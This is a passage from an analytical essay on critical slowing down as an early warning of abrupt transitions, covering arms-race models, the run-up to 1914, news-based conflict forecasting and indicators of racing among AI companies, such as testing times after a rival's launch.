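An analyst would also have to watch the right quantity. As the fold approaches in this model, only the level of arms common to both countries recovers more slowly. The gap between the countries closes at a rate equal to the cost plus the slope, so it closes faster, in about 1.9 time units at zero hostility and 1.1 at a hostility of 0.07. Someone who tracked only the balance of arms would see it become steadier just before both countries began to race. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a similar problem in an ecological model of young fish, adult fish and predators, where the signal appeared only in the numbers of young, and only when the shocks struck the young.

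### Jumps that come without slowing

Slowing recovery does not warn of a jump caused by a large shock. At a hostility of 0.05, the two rivals recover from small disturbances in a reasonable time, but a crisis that adds 0.5 units to each arsenal starts a race. The recovery rate measures how quickly the rivals return to balance after a small disturbance, not how large a shock they can withstand. Slowing can still indicate that smaller shocks have become dangerous, because recovery slows as the shock needed to start a race gets smaller, as the last two columns of the table show.

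Many small shocks that by chance push in the same direction can cause a jump, just as a single large shock can. Such jumps may never be detectable in advance, according to *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013).

Conditions can also change too fast for the system to follow. Take the same fold equation with m fixed, and let both equilibria slide downwards at a steady speed v. The state has to keep moving to stay near its equilibrium. Let y be its position relative to the moving midpoint between the two equilibria. Then

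$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - m + v$$

If v is less than m, the system's state follows the moving equilibrium at a constant lag, but if v is greater than m, it falls behind, crosses the moving threshold and escapes. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) distinguishes these jumps from those at a fold in that a stable equilibrium exists at every moment. An analyst who checked only whether restraint was still possible under present conditions would therefore see no warning.

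Some of these jumps give a warning. In the example, the recovery rate is 2√(m − v), so recovery slows if the speed itself increases gradually. Ashwin and colleagues expect the usual methods to work in cases like this, where a change of viewpoint turns the jump into an ordinary fold. These methods help less if the speed rises suddenly.

A jump in one system can suddenly bring a linked system closer to a fold. In the coupled model of Brummitt and colleagues, with a link of 0.1 and a pressure of 0.25 on the second system, the second system stays calm when the first jumps, but its recovery time rises from about 0.7 to 2.6. Because this rise happens in one step, a method that looks for a gradual trend beforehand would find none.

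People can also jump early because they see what is coming. In the war-policy example with the cost at 8, the recovery rate falls from 8.4 at a threat of 5 to 5.0 at a threat of 8, and reaches zero at 10. A government following the Maxwell rule goes to war at 8, before most of the slowing occurs. It is unclear how often people foresee wars. *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) used government bond yields from 1816 to 2007 and found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war, though governments planning an attack may know more than their creditors.

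Finally, variance and autocorrelation can fall before a jump instead of rising. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes this happening when valleys become narrower and steeper as conditions change. Two armies on high alert might behave this way if each immediately corrected every small deviation, and the border would look unusually quiet.

### Slowing without a jump

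Recovery can slow even when no jump is coming. In the two-rival model with a cost of 0.70, arms always change smoothly, yet the recovery time rises from 1.4 time units at zero hostility to about 20 at a hostility of 0.154, then falls again. This peak is twice the recovery time of the rivals in the table at a hostility of 0.07, who are close to a real fold.

Richardson's linear model gives the same false impression, although it has no second stable level. With an expense coefficient of 2, raising the reaction coefficient from 1 to 1.9 lengthens the recovery time from 1 year to 10. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) lists several other situations in which the recovery rate approaches zero, including the onset of regular cycles. Slowing is therefore evidence that a system is losing stability, but not that it has a second stable state.

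Even when a fold is coming, the slowing of recovery is hard to detect in a short record. A standard result in statistics implies that measuring a recovery rate to within about 30% takes a record about 22 times as long as the recovery time. If disturbances to military spending fade in two years, the record must cover about 44 years of unchanged conditions. It must be even longer near the fold, because recovery takes longer there.

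Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often such warnings fail. They used three records: a simulated population heading for collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record of the start of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a fold, then generated 500 artificial series from each model. The table shows how many of the approaching collapses each method detected when 5% of the stable series set off a false alarm.

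| Record | Observations | Caught by a trend in variance | Caught by fitting the fold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, the trend in variance did no better than chance. Using it to catch 90% of the collapses would have meant false alarms in 49% of the stable series for the simulated population, 81% for the water fleas and 93% for the ice core. With the fitted model, the figures would have been 55%, 35% and 0%. However, the test favoured the fitted model because the artificial series came from the model it assumed.

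The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common the danger is. If ten of every hundred pairs of rivals are approaching a fold, a method that catches 25% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about seven alarms, of which two or three will be correct.

A further problem with historical studies is that researchers usually pick cases that ended in a jump. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions, and 266 collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation rose more often than in the simulations as a whole, although nothing was pushing the populations towards a fold. A population needs a run of bad steps to cross the threshold by chance, and such a run looks like rising autocorrelation.

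A study of the years before 1914 selects its case in the same way. A fair test would also include crises that passed, such as those over Morocco, and decades in which little happened. Experiments avoid the problem by running many copies of the same system, with controls. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings cite successes with yeast, with light-stressed bacteria and with a whole lake that researchers pushed towards a transition while monitoring an undisturbed lake next to it. So the signal is real, but those experimenters already knew that a fold was likely.

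Warning signals have performed worse outside experiments. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes. Many of the lakes had changed abruptly, but only four of the plankton series showed the bistability and hysteresis expected of a fold. Most of the warning signals did no better than chance, and a machine-learning method designed to give early warning also did poorly. After the researchers cut each record off at its transition, the median length was 17 years. Lakes have been central to research on abrupt shifts in ecosystems, and few arms races offer better data.

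### What happened before 1914

Morrison and colleagues tested the idea on their network model and then on Europe. In simulations, they disturbed the peaceful state and measured how fast relationships recovered. The recovery rate was about 0.2 times the distance to the bifurcation raised to the power 0.51, which is very close to a square root. It fell from 0.47 at a distance of 5.87 to 0.11 at a distance of 0.35. They varied the size of the disturbance instead of slowly raising the sensitivity, so this checks the model's mathematics more than it tests whether the warning would work in practice.

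For Europe, they treated the alliances and long-standing rivalries of the five great powers as the equilibrium, and each military dispute as a disturbance. They then measured how quickly relations recovered after each dispute in the four decades before the war. The recovery rates varied widely and showed no consistent decline.

Selecting a case that ended in war should have made slowing easier to find, so its absence is some evidence against slowing as a warning sign. But the model predicts only a modest effect. At the sensitivity chosen for 1913, a disturbance that sharpened the division between the blocs would take 1.9 times as long to fade as it would with no third-party pressure. Scattered disputes among five countries could easily hide a change of that size. The result is also consistent with Europe having been well short of the fold and going to war because of a large shock.

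By contrast, Manus Midlarsky argued in the 1980s that disputes take longer to resolve as a general war approaches, and so pile up. Morrison and colleagues report that he found such a build-up before the First World War, and that disputes involving smaller powers were an essential part of it. Their own data left out those smaller-power disputes.

Open disputes can also pile up because more of them are starting. The number open at any time is roughly the number that start each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If two start each year and each lasts six months, one is open on average. That rises to two if disputes last a year, which would be slowing, or if four start each year. Only the longer disputes would be evidence of an approaching fold, so the length of each dispute is the figure to look for.

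The most encouraging evidence of warning signs in societies comes from archaeology. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used tree rings to count how many trees people in the American Southwest felled for building each year between about 500 and 1300. Building slumped five times in this period, and most of the slumps came with new settlement patterns, pottery and beliefs. Autocorrelation and variance in tree-felling rose in the decades before all but one of the slumps. The researchers estimated a 0.4% probability that such a set of rises in autocorrelation would occur by chance.

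The last and most dramatic collapse, when the farmers left the region altogether during a severe climatic downturn, was the exception. That would make sense if an outside shock caused it. Poor harvests alone don't explain the other four collapses, because equally bad years often passed without one. But tree-felling is an indirect measure of social stability, and every period in the study ended in a slump, so there was no stable century for comparison. Few wars have annual records as long as this study's.

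### Forecasting from news and events

Ordinary conflict forecasting uses whatever has preceded wars in the past, whether or not there is a fold. In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) built a weekly index of tension from historical newspapers and found that conflict-related news increased dramatically before wars. Using only information available at the time, the index could predict the onset of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. It gave warning more than a year before wars between states and six months before civil wars.

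A finding in *Saving Human Lives* (2014) seems to connect this work with critical slowing down. In weekly data on 167 countries from 1902 to 2011, the probability of an interstate war within three months rose with the weekly change in conflict news and with how much the amount of news had varied over the past year. The paper links the second result to the rising variance that precedes critical transitions.

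Greater variation in news coverage is weak evidence of slowing. Random counts vary more when their average is higher, so a country with four times as many conflict stories will show about twice the weekly variation even if nothing has slowed. *Saving Human Lives* itself offers a simpler explanation, that journalists disagree more about the outcome as a crisis deepens. A better test would be whether coverage takes longer to subside after each scare. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) proposes a similar approach, tracking changes in the level, correlation and clustering of emotions such as anxiety and outrage in the news.

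Event data, which record who did what to whom, also help over short periods. *Forecasting Civil Wars* found that a small model based on theories of escalation did better than models based on countries' lasting characteristics, and better than models that searched the data without a theory. For disputes between states, HCSS's *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction* combines both kinds of information, with 11 structural features and 268 monthly counts of events. (HCSS is the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies.)

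These methods have far more evidence behind them than critical slowing down has, because they can use data from many countries instead of one long record. But they still predict sudden jumps poorly. *Forecasting Scary Events* notes that the start of a conflict is much harder to predict than its continuation or escalation, partly because it is rare. The economists Mueller and Rauh can identify about 80% of civil war onsets from the topics of news articles, according to the Barcelona School of Economics post *Can machine learning help policymakers detect conflict?* If such a model also raised a false alarm for 10% of peaceful countries, and one country in a hundred was about to enter a war, only about one alarm in thirteen would be right.

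Bistability is also a reason for forecasters to be careful about how they express their results. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, argue for forecasting the whole range of possible death tolls instead of a single number. If a crisis has a 90% chance of ending with 100 deaths and a 10% chance of becoming a war with 50,000, the average is about 5,100, which is far from either outcome.

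### What to watch in AI competition

For AI companies, a rival's launch is a natural disturbance. Suppose a company normally tests each new model for eight weeks but cuts this to four after a rival's launch. If its next models get six weeks, then seven, then seven and a half, the shortfall halves with each release. If they get 4.8 weeks, then 5.4, then 5.9, the shortfall shrinks by only a fifth each time, and the company recovers about a third as fast. A shift from the first pattern to the second over several years would be critical slowing down.

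The same test could apply to the time between releases, or to the share of staff and computing power used for safety. By this measure, players in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race recovered quickly after a rival made an unsafe move.

Release dates are public, so anyone can compile the intervals between releases. Testing times are harder to find because outsiders depend on what companies disclose, and companies may define testing differently. Some of the best data, such as how often managers overrule a request for more time, would exist only inside the companies.

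The records are also too short for this method. If testing times take six months to recover from a rival's launch, measuring the recovery rate to within 30% would require about 11 years of stable conditions. In that time the technology, the leading companies and the meaning of a "release" would all have changed. Even if recovery took only two months, the measurement would require nearly four years.

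Rapid change also makes it hard to define the normal testing time to which a company should return. Testing might get shorter because automated tools do it faster, with no loss of safety. An analyst could subtract a trend to allow for this, but a few dozen releases are too few to show which trend is right, and a poor choice could create a false warning or hide a real one. A company that knew outsiders were watching its testing times could also keep the reported times constant while testing less thoroughly.

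The alternative is to watch the conditions that move the fold. The candidates below include both kinds of indicator.

| What to watch | Sign of danger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time after a rival's launch | Takes more releases to return to normal | Few launches, and better tools also shorten testing |
| Intervals between releases, across all leading companies | Short intervals persist for longer after each burst | New chips and customer demand also affect timing |
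| Share of resources spent on safety | Emergency cuts become permanent | Companies define safety work differently |
| Leaders' confidence that rivals would hold back | Falls steadily | Leaders have reasons to misstate it |
| Time needed to discover that a rival has broken an agreement | Gets longer | Companies can keep their strongest models secret |
| Size of the lead | Shrinks | A company can lead in one skill and trail in another |

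The last three signs are conditions, which have the advantage that a single reading is informative, whereas recovery has to be measured over many disturbances. Sudden changes and the speed of change also show up at once. Speed matters if the danger is that agreements can't keep up. For example, tests that both sides trust this year may be useless for next year's models, so restraint could fail even though a workable agreement exists at every moment.

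Trust, detection time and the lead are hard to use as warning signs because nobody knows where their thresholds are. The race models give definite values, but these depend on illustrative payoffs. A fall in trust from 60% to 50% might be harmless or might trigger a jump. Recovery times could in principle help, because they lengthen as the system approaches the fold, wherever the fold is.

For now, the conditions are a better guide to AI competition than recovery measures, which are worth collecting mainly as a check. If trust were falling and companies were also taking longer to restore their testing times, that would be more worrying than either alone. A stable lead does not prove that the competition is safe, because the lead is a gap between rivals, and in the two-rival model that gap becomes steadier near the fold.

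### Acting before or after the jump

Because of hysteresis, rivals have to lower hostility further if they wait until after a jump. In the two-rival model at a hostility of 0.073, lowering hostility by 0.023 before a jump cuts the recovery time from 28 time units to 3.6 and raises the shock that the rivals can absorb from 0.06 to 0.45. After a jump, they have to lower hostility by 0.054 to undo it, more than twice as much, and they remain heavily armed until they do.

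This affects how reliable an alarm has to be. If effort were the only consideration, and effort were proportional to the reduction in hostility, acting early would be worthwhile when the chance of a jump exceeded about 43%. If the harm done while the rivals were armed were ten times the effort of disarming them, the threshold would drop to about 4%. An alarm that is right only a third of the time could then be well worth acting on. When arms are cheap enough for the race to continue without any hostility, the case for acting early is stronger still.

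Rivals can sometimes still reverse a buildup after passing the fold. Suppose hostility rises to 0.08 just as arms reach 0.31 units. The low equilibrium has disappeared, but push and pull are still nearly equal, so arms at first rise very slowly. They take about 22 time units to reach 0.58, and if the rivals bring hostility back to 0.05 before then, arms return to the low level by themselves. If the rivals can only bring it back to 0.07, they have about 12 time units. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) studies points of no return like these, which depend on how fast conditions change as well as how far.

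An AI contest might have a similar grace period if racing requires new data centres and staff. The period would be very short if the jump is a change in expectations, because a company can shorten its testing the day after it stops trusting a rival. Unfinished safety work would also build up during a race, so each month of delay would do more harm.

Acting early is risky if one side does it alone. In the stag hunt above, a country restrains itself only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. A public warning that a race is near could lower that confidence from 70% to 60% and so start the race. The warning is less dangerous if the rivals receive it together, along with a proposal, and each can check that the other is following it.
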